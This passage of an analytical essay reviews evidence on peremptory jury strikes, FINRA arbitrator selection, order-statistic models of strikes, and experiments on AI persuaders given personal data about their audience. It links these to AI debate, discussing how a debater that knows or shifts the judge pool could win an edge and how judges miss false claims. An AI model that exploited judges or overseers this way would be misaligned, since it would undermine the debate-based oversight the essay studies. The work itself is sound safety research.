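| Twelve-person, two or more black members | 84% | 82% |
| Six-person, no black members | 18% | 28% |
| Twelve-person, no black members | 3% | 2% |

The third row fits the conclusion less well. Of the 89 six-person juries, 25 had no black members, when a random draw would give about 16. A gap that large would arise by luck only around one time in a hundred. Slightly whiter panels in the smaller cases could explain some of it, and among several figures an odd one will turn up now and then. Still, strikes can balance across hundreds of trials without balancing in each one. If the defence strikes two black people in one trial and the plaintiff strikes two white people in the next, the average stays the same but neither jury has the same racial mix as its panel.

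Rose (1999), in *The Peremptory Challenge Accused of Race or Gender Discrimination*, studied jury selection in 13 felony trials in one North Carolina county. All but one of the 18 defendants were black. Lawyers struck 42 percent of the black people questioned and 49 percent of the white people, a difference that could be due to chance. But prosecutors made 71 percent of the strikes against black people, and the defence made 81 percent of those against white people. No lawyer objected that the other side was striking people because of their race.

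In eleven of the thirteen trials, the share of black people on the jury was within 11 percentage points of their share of the panel. In another trial, black people were 40 percent of the panel and 14 percent of the jury. In the last, they were 35 percent of the panel and 71 percent of the jury. Thirteen trials are too few to show how common such large differences are, but these two show that a single jury's makeup can differ greatly from its panel's even if strikes balance out on average.

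The two sides' strikes don't always even out by race, either. They did in Rose's trials partly because the defence made twice as many as the prosecution. Prosecutors used 60 percent of their strikes on black people, who were only about a third of the panel, while the defence spread its strikes over the much larger white group. Rose also cites older figures from New Mexico, where the prosecution struck 6 percent of white people and the defence 27 percent, but each side struck just over 10 percent of Hispanic people. Together, the two sides removed about a third of the white people and little more than a fifth of the Hispanic people.

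The prosecutors' side of the pattern, at least, appears in more than one county. *The Jury Sunshine Project* collected records from more than 1,300 felony trials in 100 North Carolina courthouses, covering almost 30,000 prospective jurors. Prosecutors excluded nonwhite people about twice as often as white people.

### Large effects that average out

Jurors can therefore matter a great deal even if strikes make little difference on average. Suppose that replacing one juror who leans towards conviction with one who leans towards acquittal lowers the chance of conviction by eight points. The defence makes two such replacements, and the prosecution makes two in the other direction. The jury then leans as it would have if neither side had used a strike, so a researcher who compared trials with and without strikes would find no effect. But if the defence alone had not used its strikes, the chance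 of conviction would have been 16 points higher.

A small average effect is therefore no reason for a lawyer to give up strikes. It is also weak evidence of what one side could gain if the other couldn't respond. In an AI debate, two equally capable debaters with the same influence over the judge pool might cancel each other out, as the lawyers in Cook County did. A debater could gain more if its opponent had no such influence or didn't know how to use it.

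Arizona abolished strikes in 2022, but the effect is difficult to measure. All the state's courts made the change at once, which left no similar Arizona courts to compare them with, and they did so while still recovering from the pandemic. Moro and Van der Linden point out that credible evidence about the effects of selection procedures is generally hard to get, because courts don't choose them at random. The Equal Justice Initiative, which campaigns against racial bias in jury selection, credits the abolition of strikes with making Arizona's juries more representative. That is plausible, especially where few black people are called and prosecutors could strike all of them, but more representative juries wouldn't necessarily reach different verdicts.

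### Choosing an arbitrator

Better evidence about unequal opponents comes from arbitration, in which a private decision-maker rather than a court settles a dispute. Almost all American brokerage firms require customers to agree to arbitration in advance. A customer who thinks a financial adviser cheated them therefore can't sue and has to take the claim to arbitrators supplied by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's regulator.

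The customer and the firm choose the arbitrator by a method called strike-and-rank. FINRA's computer draws a random list of ten names from a roster of more than 7,000. Each side can strike up to four of them without giving a reason, and ranks the rest. FINRA then adds the two rankings together and appoints the person with the best combined rank. Larger cases have three arbitrators, and the parties repeat the process with a separate list for each seat. (Since 2017 one type of list has had 15 names, with six strikes a side.)

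A list of ten arbitrators might run from 1, the most generous to customers, to 10, the most favourable to firms. If both sides know the order, the firm strikes 1 to 4, the customer strikes 7 to 10, and either 5 or 6 hears the case. If only the firm knows the order, and the customer strikes and ranks at random, the firm still strikes 1 to 4, so the arbitrator will be someone from 5 to 10, whose average position is 7.5. The firm also ranks 10 first if the customer hasn't struck them, which pushes the expected position above 7.5.

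*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) tested whether this happens in practice, using 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The median customer asked for $240,000, and the average award was 53 percent of the amount claimed.

They first measured each arbitrator's leaning, using a statistical model that predicted the award, as a share of the claim, from the type of complaint, the financial product, the size and complexity of the case, the adviser's history, the place and the date. By this measure, an arbitrator was industry-friendly if their cases regularly ended in lower awards than the model predicted, and consumer-friendly if the awards were regularly higher. The measure is relative, so it can show that one arbitrator is more industry-friendly than another, but not that either is unfair.

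Facts about the case explained 19 percent of the variation in awards. Adding the arbitrator's identity raised this to 55 percent, but many arbitrators had only a few cases, so some of the apparent differences between them were luck. To estimate how much, Egan and colleagues reassigned arbitrators to cases at random and reran the analysis. The random assignments raised the figure to 37 percent, so only about half of the original increase came from real differences between arbitrators. After they shrank their estimates to allow for noise, a typical difference between arbitrators was still 14 percentage points of the claim, or $33,600 in the median case.

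For 536 of the disputes, the researchers had the random lists from which the parties chose their arbitrators. They could compare arbitrators who were available for the same case, so the strength of the case can't explain who was chosen. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards. In the larger set of cases, for which the lists weren't available, arbitrators who were more industry-friendly by a typical amount were chosen 8.5 percent more often, compared with 33 percent more often in the cases with lists.

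A change in the rules makes it less likely that industry-friendly arbitrators are chosen simply because they are better at the job and both sides like them. Until 2007 each side could strike as many names as it wanted, and then FINRA introduced the limit of four. If firms were getting friendly arbitrators by striking the others, the limit should have weakened their advantage, and it did, by more than half. This is one of the few direct measurements of the effect of restricting strikes, and it suggests that a limit protects the party that knows less.

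Knowledge helped customers too. Those with lawyers from a bar association that specialises in these claims got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher than those of arbitrators chosen when customers represented themselves. Some of this gap may arise because specialist lawyers probably also argue better and win larger awards, which then make their arbitrators look more generous. But the gap is what one would expect if the firms' advantage comes from information.

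### Strangers and people with a record

Arbitrators have a record of past decisions, while jurors are strangers whom lawyers meet once and whose first votes they almost never learn. In the average case in the study, the arbitrator had 11 earlier or later arbitrations in the data, four of them consumer disputes. That isn't many, but it was apparently enough to be useful.

The arbitrators' backgrounds also helped predict their awards. About 40 percent of them had worked in the securities industry. Those who had faced customer complaints tended to give lower awards, and those a firm had fired tended to give higher ones. Lawyers picking a jury rarely know anything about the jurors that is so relevant to the case.

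FINRA publishes the awards, so anyone can study them. But a brokerage firm that expects to be in arbitration repeatedly can study the records once and reuse what it learns, while most customers will go to arbitration only once in their lives. Seru (2023) writes that securities firms carefully track arbitration results over time. His summary is on the website of an association of customers' lawyers, which has an interest in this claim. In their research, Seru, Egan and Matvos treat the existence of firms' private "strike lists" as anecdotal, and they found only modest evidence that firms with more arbitration experience chose friendlier arbitrators.

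Arbitration between unions and employers offers a contrast, because both sides are repeat players. Egan and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found arbitrators in such disputes more or less interchangeable. If an arbitrator becomes known for favouring one side, the other side strikes them, so those who want to keep working have a reason to avoid favouring either side. These arbitrators had records too, but neither side could gain an advantage from them. A party seems to gain an advantage when it understands a record that its opponent doesn't.

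This is some evidence that jury selection achieves little partly because lawyers lack data, and not only because people are hard to predict. It isn't conclusive, because arbitrators also decide alone or in threes and can award any share of a claim, so one person's leaning affects the result more easily than it would on a jury of twelve.

The firms' advantage also has limits. Egan and colleagues modeled the market for arbitrators and estimated that if neither side had any say in who was appointed, the average award would rise by 8 percentage points of the amount claimed, or about $60,000. They attribute roughly 60 percent of that rise, or about 5 points, to firms being better at striking arbitrators. That matters to a customer who has lost their savings, but it is small compared with the average award of 53 percent. Under the same model, giving both sides more strikes would lower awards substantially,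 so the limit on strikes appears to be one reason the advantage isn't bigger.

The other 40 percent comes from the arbitrators' incentives. They are paid only for the cases they hear, about $1,200 to $2,900 for an average one. If firms are better at striking people they don't like, every arbitrator who wants work has a reason to be slightly kinder to firms than the others on the list, and awards fall across the whole roster. Even customers who know exactly whom to strike can't avoid this effect, since everyone left on the list has the same incentive. This part of the estimate depends more on the model, because comparing arbitrators with one another can't reveal a shift that affects all of them. The model predicts that doubling arbitrators' pay, which some people had proposed as a way to help customers, would cut the average award by about $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to lose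 by annoying the firms.

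## Mathematical models of what strikes can achieve

Mathematical models can show what strikes would achieve if lawyers could read jurors perfectly, provided the models' assumptions are reasonable. Court records can't show this because no lawyer has had that ability. Researchers can also vary one factor at a time in a model, such as how well a lawyer reads jurors or how many strikes each side gets.

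In most of these models, each person on the panel has some probability of voting to convict, and both lawyers know it. The prosecution strikes the people least likely to convict, and the defence strikes the people most likely to.

### When both sides strike well

If 36 potential jurors are ranked from least to most likely to convict and each side has 12 strikes, the prosecution removes the first 12 and the defence removes the last 12. The people ranked 13 to 24 become the jury.

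Statisticians call the value at a given place in such a line an order statistic. One person drawn at random could have almost any leaning, but the 18th person out of 36 will nearly always be close to the middle of the population, because someone extreme can hold that place only if about half the panel is at least as extreme.

Ford used order statistics to calculate what kind of jury is left after strikes. In his model population, the average person has a 55.56 percent chance of voting to convict in a random criminal case. Most people are near that average, and only about 2 percent are more than 85 percent likely to vote to convict. Nobody has measured the real distribution, so Ford chose one that seemed realistic.

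| Strikes for each side | Panel | Jurors' average probability of convicting | Spread among jurors (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any size | 55.56% | 0.157 |
| 3 | 18 | 55.82% | 0.090 |
| 12 | 36 | 55.94% | 0.054 |
| 24 | 60 | 55.96% | 0.037 |

Even when the lawyers remove 48 people out of 60, the jurors' average likelihood of convicting rises by only 0.4 percentage points, but the spread falls by about three-quarters. In Ford's simulations, the members of a typical jury chosen at random ranged from 30 to 80 percent likely to convict. After the heaviest striking, they ranged from 52 to 60 percent.

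The average moves because equal striking pulls a jury from the mean of the population towards its median. Suppose five people have probabilities of voting to convict of 10, 60, 60, 65 and 70 percent. Their mean is 53 percent, pulled down mostly by the person at 10. If each side strikes one person, the remaining three average about 62 percent. The average rises even though the lawyers were equally skilful, because the defence lost a strongly favourable juror and the prosecution lost only a mildly favourable one.

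In Ford's main population the mean and the median are less than half a point apart, so strikes could barely move the average. They can move it further in a more skewed population. When Ford gave the average person an 83.3 percent chance of convicting, with a long tail of sceptics, 24 strikes a side raised the jurors' average to 86.9 percent. He suspects that the real population is skewed towards conviction, since federal juries convict in 84 percent of trials. But the conviction rate is weak evidence of jurors' leanings, because prosecutors also tend to bring strong cases.

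### When both sides know every vote

Knowing someone's general leaning towards conviction leaves much uncertainty about their vote in a particular case, because a person who convicts in 56 percent of cases may vote either way. Ford therefore built another model, in which the lawyers know exactly how each panel member would vote in the case at hand.

Suppose 20 of the 36 people would vote guilty and 16 would vote not guilty. The defence strikes 12 of the 20, the prosecution strikes 12 of the 16, and the jury begins with eight votes for guilty and four for not guilty. The guilty side still leads by four votes, but because the jury is smaller than the panel, its share has grown from 56 to 67 percent. If the panel had split 27 to 9, the prosecution could have removed all nine of its opponents, and the jury would have been unanimous for guilty from the start.

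When both sides are equally skilled, their strikes therefore enlarge the panel's existing majority. This table shows the average number of jurors, out of 12, who belong to the majority of the population.

| Strikes for each side | 51% majority | 55% majority | 65% majority | 75% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
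| 24 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 12.0 |

Even when a population is split exactly in half, a panel drawn from it usually has a majority, which strikes can enlarge. With 36 strikes a side, which is more than any state normally allows but fewer than some trials have had, 44 percent of juries would start with at least ten votes on the same side. Half of those juries would lean towards conviction and half towards acquittal. The strikes wouldn't favour either party on average, but the outcome would depend much more on which panel was drawn.

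The same strikes can make jurors more moderate and juries more lopsided. This happens because the lawyers keep the middle of the panel, which is usually a little to one side of the middle of the population. The twelve people who remain are all fairly moderate, but they tend to lean the same way.

Moro and Van der Linden prove a general version of this for the struck-jury procedure. By their formula, the chance that at least nine of 12 jurors fall on the same side of the population's median is about 15 percent without strikes and about 31 percent with six well-used strikes on each side. So strikes do remove extremes of partiality, as their defenders say, but they also make the jury less likely to contain a balance of views.

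### Striking without seeing the replacement

Strike-and-replace is harder to model, because the lawyers can't rank the whole panel before they strike. Brams and Davis (1978), in *Optimal Jury Selection*, treated it as a game and found each side's best strategy. The prosecution strikes anyone whose probability of convicting is below one threshold, the defence strikes anyone above a higher threshold, and both accept anyone in between.

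The thresholds depend on how many seats are still empty and how many strikes each side has left, so the calculation runs backwards from the end of the game. The smallest possible case has one seat to fill and one strike for each side, and here we assume probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

- If neither side has a strike left, the next person takes the seat. On average that person has a 50 percent chance of convicting.
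- If only the defence has a strike, it rejects anyone above 50. Half the time it keeps someone who averages 25, and half the time it gets a replacement who averages 50, so it can expect 37.5.
- If only the prosecution has a strike, it can expect 62.5 for the same reason.
- If both have a strike and the defence uses its own, the prosecution becomes the only side with one, and the expected result is 62.5. The defence should therefore strike only people above 62.5. The prosecution should strike only people below 37.5.

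So a defence lawyer should accept someone who is 60 percent likely to convict, even though the average replacement would be better, because using the strike would give the prosecution the last choice. For a real jury, a computer repeats this calculation for every combination of empty seats and remaining strikes.

Ford gives a rule of thumb that a lawyer could use without a computer. If each side has ten strikes and 12 seats are open, at most 32 people can be considered, and each side should strike anyone who seems to be among the worst 10 in 32, or 31 percent. The cut-off shifts as the seats fill. If both sides still had all ten strikes with two seats left, they should strike anyone in the worst 45 percent. Joan Little's lawyers did something similar, becoming much choosier near the end, when they had nearly all their strikes left.

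In this game, the two sides never want to strike the same person, because the defence's threshold is always higher than the prosecution's. Finkelstein and Levin used the same idea when they treated overlapping strikes in New York as a sign of guesswork.

To support their comparison of Florida defendants, Kostyshak and Sukhatme analyse the simplest decision in the game, where the defence has one strike left and the prosecution has none. They prove that for some pools of jurors, the lawyer should make the same decision whatever the facts of the case. With such a pool, lawyers who expect to lose would have no reason to strike more freely, but real pools may not have this property.

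### Extreme jurors and minorities

Moro and Van der Linden simulated the two procedures using Brams and Davis's strategy, with 12 jurors and six strikes a side. More than 70 percent of randomly chosen juries included at least one person from the tenth of the population least likely to convict. The share was between 27 and 29 percent under strike-and-replace and below 1 percent under the struck-jury procedure.

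The gap is so large because jurors from the bottom tenth can get through strike-and-replace more easily. In the struck-jury model, the prosecution removes the six people least likely to convict from a panel of 24. Someone from the bottom tenth can remain only if the panel includes at least seven such people, although the expected number is only between two and three. Under strike-and-replace, even one such person can be seated if they arrive after the prosecution has run out of strikes. A prosecutor with few strikes left may also accept an unfavorable juror to save a strike for a worse one.

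A procedure that is better at removing extreme jurors can also seat fewer minority jurors. In the earlier example with one seat and one strike per side, suppose that 10 percent of the population belongs to a group whose members are all less likely to convict than everyone else. The struck-jury procedure always seats the middle person of three, who comes from the minority only if at least two of the three do. That happens about 3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent under a random draw. Under strike-and-replace, the chance is 6.6 percent, because the prosecution may have already used its strike on a majority juror who seemed relatively unlikely to convict when a minority juror appears.

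The same thing happens with full juries if the groups are far apart. In the most polarised simulation, members of one group were on average about 17 percent likely to convict, and members of the other about 83 percent. With a minority of 10 percent, 72 percent of random juries included at least one minority member. Strike-and-replace reduced this to 17 percent, and the struck-jury procedure to 2 percent. But when the groups differed only mildly, the choice of procedure hardly mattered, with strike-and-replace giving 67 percent and the struck-jury procedure 64 percent.

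The lawyers in this model strike people only for their leanings, not for their group. If the groups were that polarised, even a perfectly enforced ban on racial strikes wouldn't prevent the loss of minority jurors. The mild case is probably closer to the truth in Cook County, where strikes left the racial mix of juries nearly unchanged on average.

Strikes should even increase the number of seats held by a small minority whose members mostly have moderate views, because the lawyers will use their strikes on people at both ends of the majority. Huey (2024), a thesis with its own model of jury selection, also finds that strikes can increase minority representation. Her model also implies that strikes can skew a jury, and she found some evidence of this in transcripts of real jury selection. The white people who were seated leaned more towards the defence than the average white person on the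 panel.

A court that wants few extreme jurors and many minority jurors can also switch to the struck-jury procedure and allow fewer strikes. In one set of simulations, Moro and Van der Linden varied the number of strikes under strike-and-replace from two to 18 a side. In every case, some smaller number of strikes under the struck-jury procedure did better on both counts. Lawyers need fewer strikes under this procedure because each one reduces extremeness more when they can see all the potential jurors.

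### When only one side can predict

All these results assume that the two sides are equally well informed. A party that hopes to gain by targeting is more interested in the case where its opponent is less well informed.

*Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) gives an extreme version, proving that strikes can't guarantee a group its fair share of seats. Suppose a panel of 32 includes a bloc of ten like-minded people, whose proportional share would be nearly four of the 12 seats. If one side has ten strikes and knows who they are, it can remove all ten, and the other side can't prevent this because strikes only remove people. The same kind of result holds for a jury of 12 drawn from any panel of 15 or more.

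That assumes perfect knowledge of who belongs to the bloc. The gain from an imperfect prediction is easy to estimate if leanings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The estimate is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true distribution.

If leanings follow a bell curve, a side that strikes the third of the panel it predicts will be worst for it would shift the average leaning of those who remain by 0.55 standard deviations in its favor. The worst third is everyone more than 0.43 standard deviations below the original average. The height of the standard curve at that point is 0.364, and dividing this by the two-thirds who remain gives 0.55.

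If the predictions were perfect, that would be the gain. But an imperfect prediction exaggerates how unusual people are. When predictions have a correlation of r with true leanings, people whom the lawyer places one standard deviation above the average are really, on average, only r standard deviations above it. The gain therefore shrinks in the same proportion:

Shift in the jury's average leaning ≈ 0.55 × r standard deviations

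The opponent then strikes another third of the panel blindly, which makes no difference on average. (On a panel of only 36 people, the multiplier is about 0.53, because small groups contain slightly fewer extreme people to remove.)

Correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give shifts of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.44 standard deviations. In Ford's main population, where one standard deviation is 15.7 percentage points, these shifts would change the average juror's probability of convicting by 1.7, 3.4 and 6.9 points. Even the smallest change, which comes from a slight advantage over a blind opponent, is about four times the 0.4 points that resulted when both sides knew everyone's leaning and removed 48 people out of 60.

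The gain depends roughly on the difference in skill between the two sides. If one side's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with jurors' true leanings, the other side's have a correlation of 0.2, and the two sides rely on unrelated information, the average leaning moves by about 0.55 × (0.4 − 0.2), or 0.11 standard deviations. A side with a correlation of 0.2 would gain the same amount against an opponent who strikes at random.

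The number of strikes enters the formula through the multiplier. Here is the shift, in standard deviations, when one side can remove a smaller or larger share of the panel:

| Share removed by the side that predicts | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| One-third | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| One-half | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

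Courts mostly limit lawyers to the top two rows. A party that could choose its favourite tenth of a pool would be in the bottom row, where even a weak prediction moves the average further than a fairly good one does in court. This bears on why the measured gains are so modest. The effects of poor prediction and too few strikes multiply, so removing both limits would help a party much more than the sum of the gains from removing each one alone.

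A third factor is how much people differ. If everybody on the panel has nearly the same leaning, the standard deviation is small, and neither better predictions nor more strikes will help much. If the population includes a few wildly hostile people, the bell curve understates what strikes can do, because each strike removes more hostility than the formula allows for. Consultants who describe their work as "deselection" assume that such people exist and that a consultant can spot them.

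The correlation in the formula is with a person's leaning, not their eventual vote. In Ford's main population, a lawyer who knew every leaning exactly would still predict individual votes with a correlation of only about 0.32, because most people there could vote either way. Mock-juror studies measured correlations with votes, so their results need to be adjusted before they are used in the formula.

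### From votes to verdicts

The same change in jurors' votes can produce a large or a small change in verdicts. Tindale and Nagao (1986), in *An assessment of the potential utility of "scientific jury selection"*, assessed the method's value with what they called a "thought experiment". Such an exercise assumes an improvement in the choice of jurors and calculates how verdicts would change, so it needs no new trials.

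The calculation needs a rule that connects the first ballot to the verdict. In Brams and Davis's game, as Moro and Van der Linden present it, the lawyers multiply the jurors' probabilities of convicting, as if all 12 people voted separately and every vote had to be guilty. This may be good enough for ranking jurors, but it can't be right as a forecast, because real jurors talk and some of them change their minds. Under this rule, 12 jurors who each had a 56 percent chance of voting guilty would convict less than once in a thousand trials.

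*Measuring Fairness* (Edwards, 2026) models jury deliberation as a series of rounds. In each round, one juror on each side wavers. Half of a waverer's decision is a coin toss, which represents personal doubts, and the other half depends on how many jurors favour a guilty verdict. The guilty side gains a vote if both waverers choose guilty and loses one if both choose not guilty. Otherwise, nothing changes. The rounds continue until all the jurors agree, and the model leaves out hung juries. Edwards checked it against 29 studies of deliberation, most of them from the review by Devine and colleagues.

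As in the pattern that Zeisel and Diamond used, the chance of conviction rises most steeply when the jury starts out closely divided. A jury of 12 that begins with six guilty votes convicts 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for seven votes and 72 percent for eight, so each extra guilty vote in this range adds about 22 percentage points.

This makes Ford's example of equal skill look more serious. If the court drew 12 people at random from the panel that split 20 to 16, Edwards's figures would imply a 44 percent chance of conviction. After each side has used its 12 strikes perfectly, the jury starts at eight to four and the chance is 72 percent. The defendant would have been much better off without any strikes, even though both lawyers used them equally well.

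The same figures give a rough answer for the lawyer with a blind opponent. Suppose a panel is drawn from Ford's main population, a prosecutor strikes the worst third, and the remaining jurors vote independently on the first ballot.

| Correlation of the prosecutor's predictions with true leanings | Average juror's probability of convicting | Chance that the jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | 55.6% | 45% |
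| 0.2 | 57.3% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 59.0% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 62.4% | 58% |

Deliberation roughly doubles the gain here, because jurors who start in the majority tend to win over the rest. It would add much less in an already lopsided case.

An advantage of seven points, as in the third row, would be well worth paying for in a serious case. But to have a good chance of detecting it by comparing verdicts, researchers would need more than 800 trials with the skilled prosecutor and as many without. Zeisel and Diamond had 12 trials in all. Small studies have failed to find an effect on verdicts, but they could easily have missed one that clients would care about.

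Edwards thinks strikes have only a mild effect, partly because the two sides' strikes cancel each other out and partly because lawyers are bad at predicting how jurors will vote. By default, his software models lawyers as aiming 15 percent of their strikes correctly and using the rest at random. On an evenly split panel, 57.5 percent of strikes would then remove a hostile vote, compared with 50 percent if all strikes were random.

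That setting looks too pessimistic for a well-informed lawyer. Edwards cites research in which the facts available from questionnaires explained 10 to 15 percent of the variance in jurors' first votes. The upper figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.39 between predicted and actual votes. Under the bell-curve assumption, a lawyer who used predictions that good to strike the worst third of an evenly split panel would remove a hostile vote about 71 percent of the time. His point about cancellation is stronger, but it fails when only one side can predict votes.

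Like deliberation, the majority vote that Irving and colleagues suggested for AI debate can magnify a shift in the average decision-maker. Voting helps if judges have different biases that tend to cancel out. But if a debater shifts the whole judge pool, the average judge's chance of favouring it might rise from 55.6 to 59.0 percent. With one judge per debate, its chance of winning would then rise by the same 3.4 points. With a majority vote of three independent judges, it would rise by 5 points, from 58.3 to 63.3 percent. Adding more judges would at first increase the gain further.

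## Experiments with AI persuaders that know their audience

An AI persuader usually can't choose its audience, but it can still tailor its argument to them. Researchers can measure the value of tailoring more cleanly than the value of striking a juror. They give a model facts about a randomly chosen group of the people it talks to, then compare how far opinions move in that group and among the rest.

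### Six facts about an opponent

The best-known positive result comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper. A journal published a later version in 2025. The researchers recruited 820 Americans for short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Each participant got a topic, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and a randomly chosen side to argue. The debates had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

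In some debates, one side also received the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how much more likely people were to move toward their opponent's view than in ordinary debates between two people.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person who had the six facts | −17% | −46% to +27% |
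| GPT-4 without them | +21% | −17% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with them | +82% | +26% to +161% |

The 82 percent figure compares GPT-4 given personal facts with a person not given them, so it combines the effect of the facts with that of GPT-4's general skill. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect, which was to raise the odds of ending above a given level of agreement by about 50 percent (1.817 / 1.213 = 1.50). If half the people who met the uninformed model ended above that level, about 60 percent of those who met the informed one would.

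That gain is large but very uncertain, because the p-value of 0.04 implies a confidence interval from about 2 to 120 percent. The raw opinion shifts were also small. People who faced the informed GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards its side on the five-point scale, while people in the other conditions moved slightly towards the side they were arguing themselves.

Salvi and colleagues also found that the informed and uninformed versions of GPT-4 used pronouns, emotional words and analytical language in much the same way. Any effect of tailoring therefore probably came from the choice of argument rather than a change of tone. Human debaters who received personal facts got no benefit from them, perhaps because they had to read the profile and use it within the same few minutes, a problem similar to the one lawyers face in voir dire.

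### Personal data in 77,000 conversations

A much larger study found much less. For Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models tried to persuade them of a position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

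- They added the person's initial rating, and the person's own written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the same information plus nine other facts, such as age, party and how much the issue mattered to the person.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. It saw the same personal data, and at each turn it picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies.

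The third method resembles a debater that practises against a model of its judges. Yet none of the three methods added more than one point on the 100-point scale. The pooled gain was 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

Two of the persuasion strategies the researchers tested also depend on adapting to the listener. Moral reframing ties a policy to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Both did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

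### Why the two studies disagree

The difference remains when both results are expressed in the same units. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 15 to 25 points, a shift of 0.43 points would move about one more person in a hundred across the middle of the scale. The corresponding figure for the GPT-4 debates is about ten in a hundred.

Chance could account for a lot of this. One more person in a hundred is an increase of about 4 percent in the odds, which is just inside the interval for the GPT-4 debates. Like the Florida jury studies, the GPT-4 experiment was small and probably overestimated the effect.

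The quality of the personal data probably doesn't explain why the larger study found a smaller gain. That study gave its models people's opinions on the issue and their reasons, while GPT-4 had only demographic facts and party affiliation. Jury research found that opinions predict votes better than backgrounds do, so the larger study's data should have produced the larger gain.

Two differences in design could matter, though. First, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had at most six sentences to change someone's mind. Picking the right argument helps more when there is room for only one or two. In the larger study, conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a model could try several arguments and drop those that failed.

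Second, people in the larger study were discussing their own opinions, so even a model without a profile could learn a good deal about them from what they wrote. In the GPT-4 debates, people argued for randomly assigned sides, so their arguments revealed little about what they believed, and a profile could add more.

According to Salvi and colleagues' summary, earlier research was also mixed. One study of political messages found no significant benefit from tailoring, another found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were clearly more influential, and a third found a slight advantage for advertisements matched to personality. The study with 77,000 people deserves by far the most weight on the average effect in a conversation of ordinary length, but it is weaker evidence about very short debates. It also tested models from May 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may make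 better use of information about a person.

### Tailoring and general persuasive skill

Other changes to a persuader had much larger effects than personal data did. The first five rows below come from the 2025 study. The last two come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which also measured agreement with British policy positions on a 100-point scale. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough.

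| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Letting a reward model pick the replies of an open-source model | 2.3 |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a later one | 3.5 |
| Letting an AI write at full length and speed instead of a human's | 4.2 |
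| Replacing an elite human debater with an AI | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters in the last row had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. AI still beat them, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the task was to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

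In the experiments on political opinions, the researchers told the models to supply information, a strategy that doesn't require knowing anything about the listener. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a human debater's message length and typing speed, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. People who said they had relied mainly on stories, careful listening or their partner's values were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

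Making many claims may substitute for tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a listener who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one that would convince them. Knowing which claim that is would then matter more to a persuader with room for three claims than to one with room for 37. Debate protocols often set tight length limits. For example, Carro and colleagues told debaters in their 2026 experiments to stay within 100 words per turn, for three turns. If this explanation is right, tailoring would help more in a short debate than its small gain in open-ended conversations suggests.

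An AI debater also faces an opponent, while the persuaders in these studies did not. Two copies of the same model have the same general skill, so the large gains at the bottom of the table would mostly cancel out. If only one debater knew something about the judge, it would keep whatever advantage that knowledge gave it.

An opponent can also point out false claims, which seems to matter because listeners rarely noticed them on their own. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

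The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That decline is reassuring about elections but not about debates, because a judge votes as soon as the argument ends.

### Debates before judges with known views

Few debate experiments have recorded what judges believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited as judges 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, with no information about the judge.

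Debate raised accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, from 64.2 to 71.1 percent among the mainstream judges and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent among the sceptics. The study's summary gives gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. The gains differ because the adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

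The comparison with the adviser probably also makes debate look better than it is, because the researchers had, in effect, done jury selection for the debates. They ran the adviser sessions first, then invited 51 of the participants back to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

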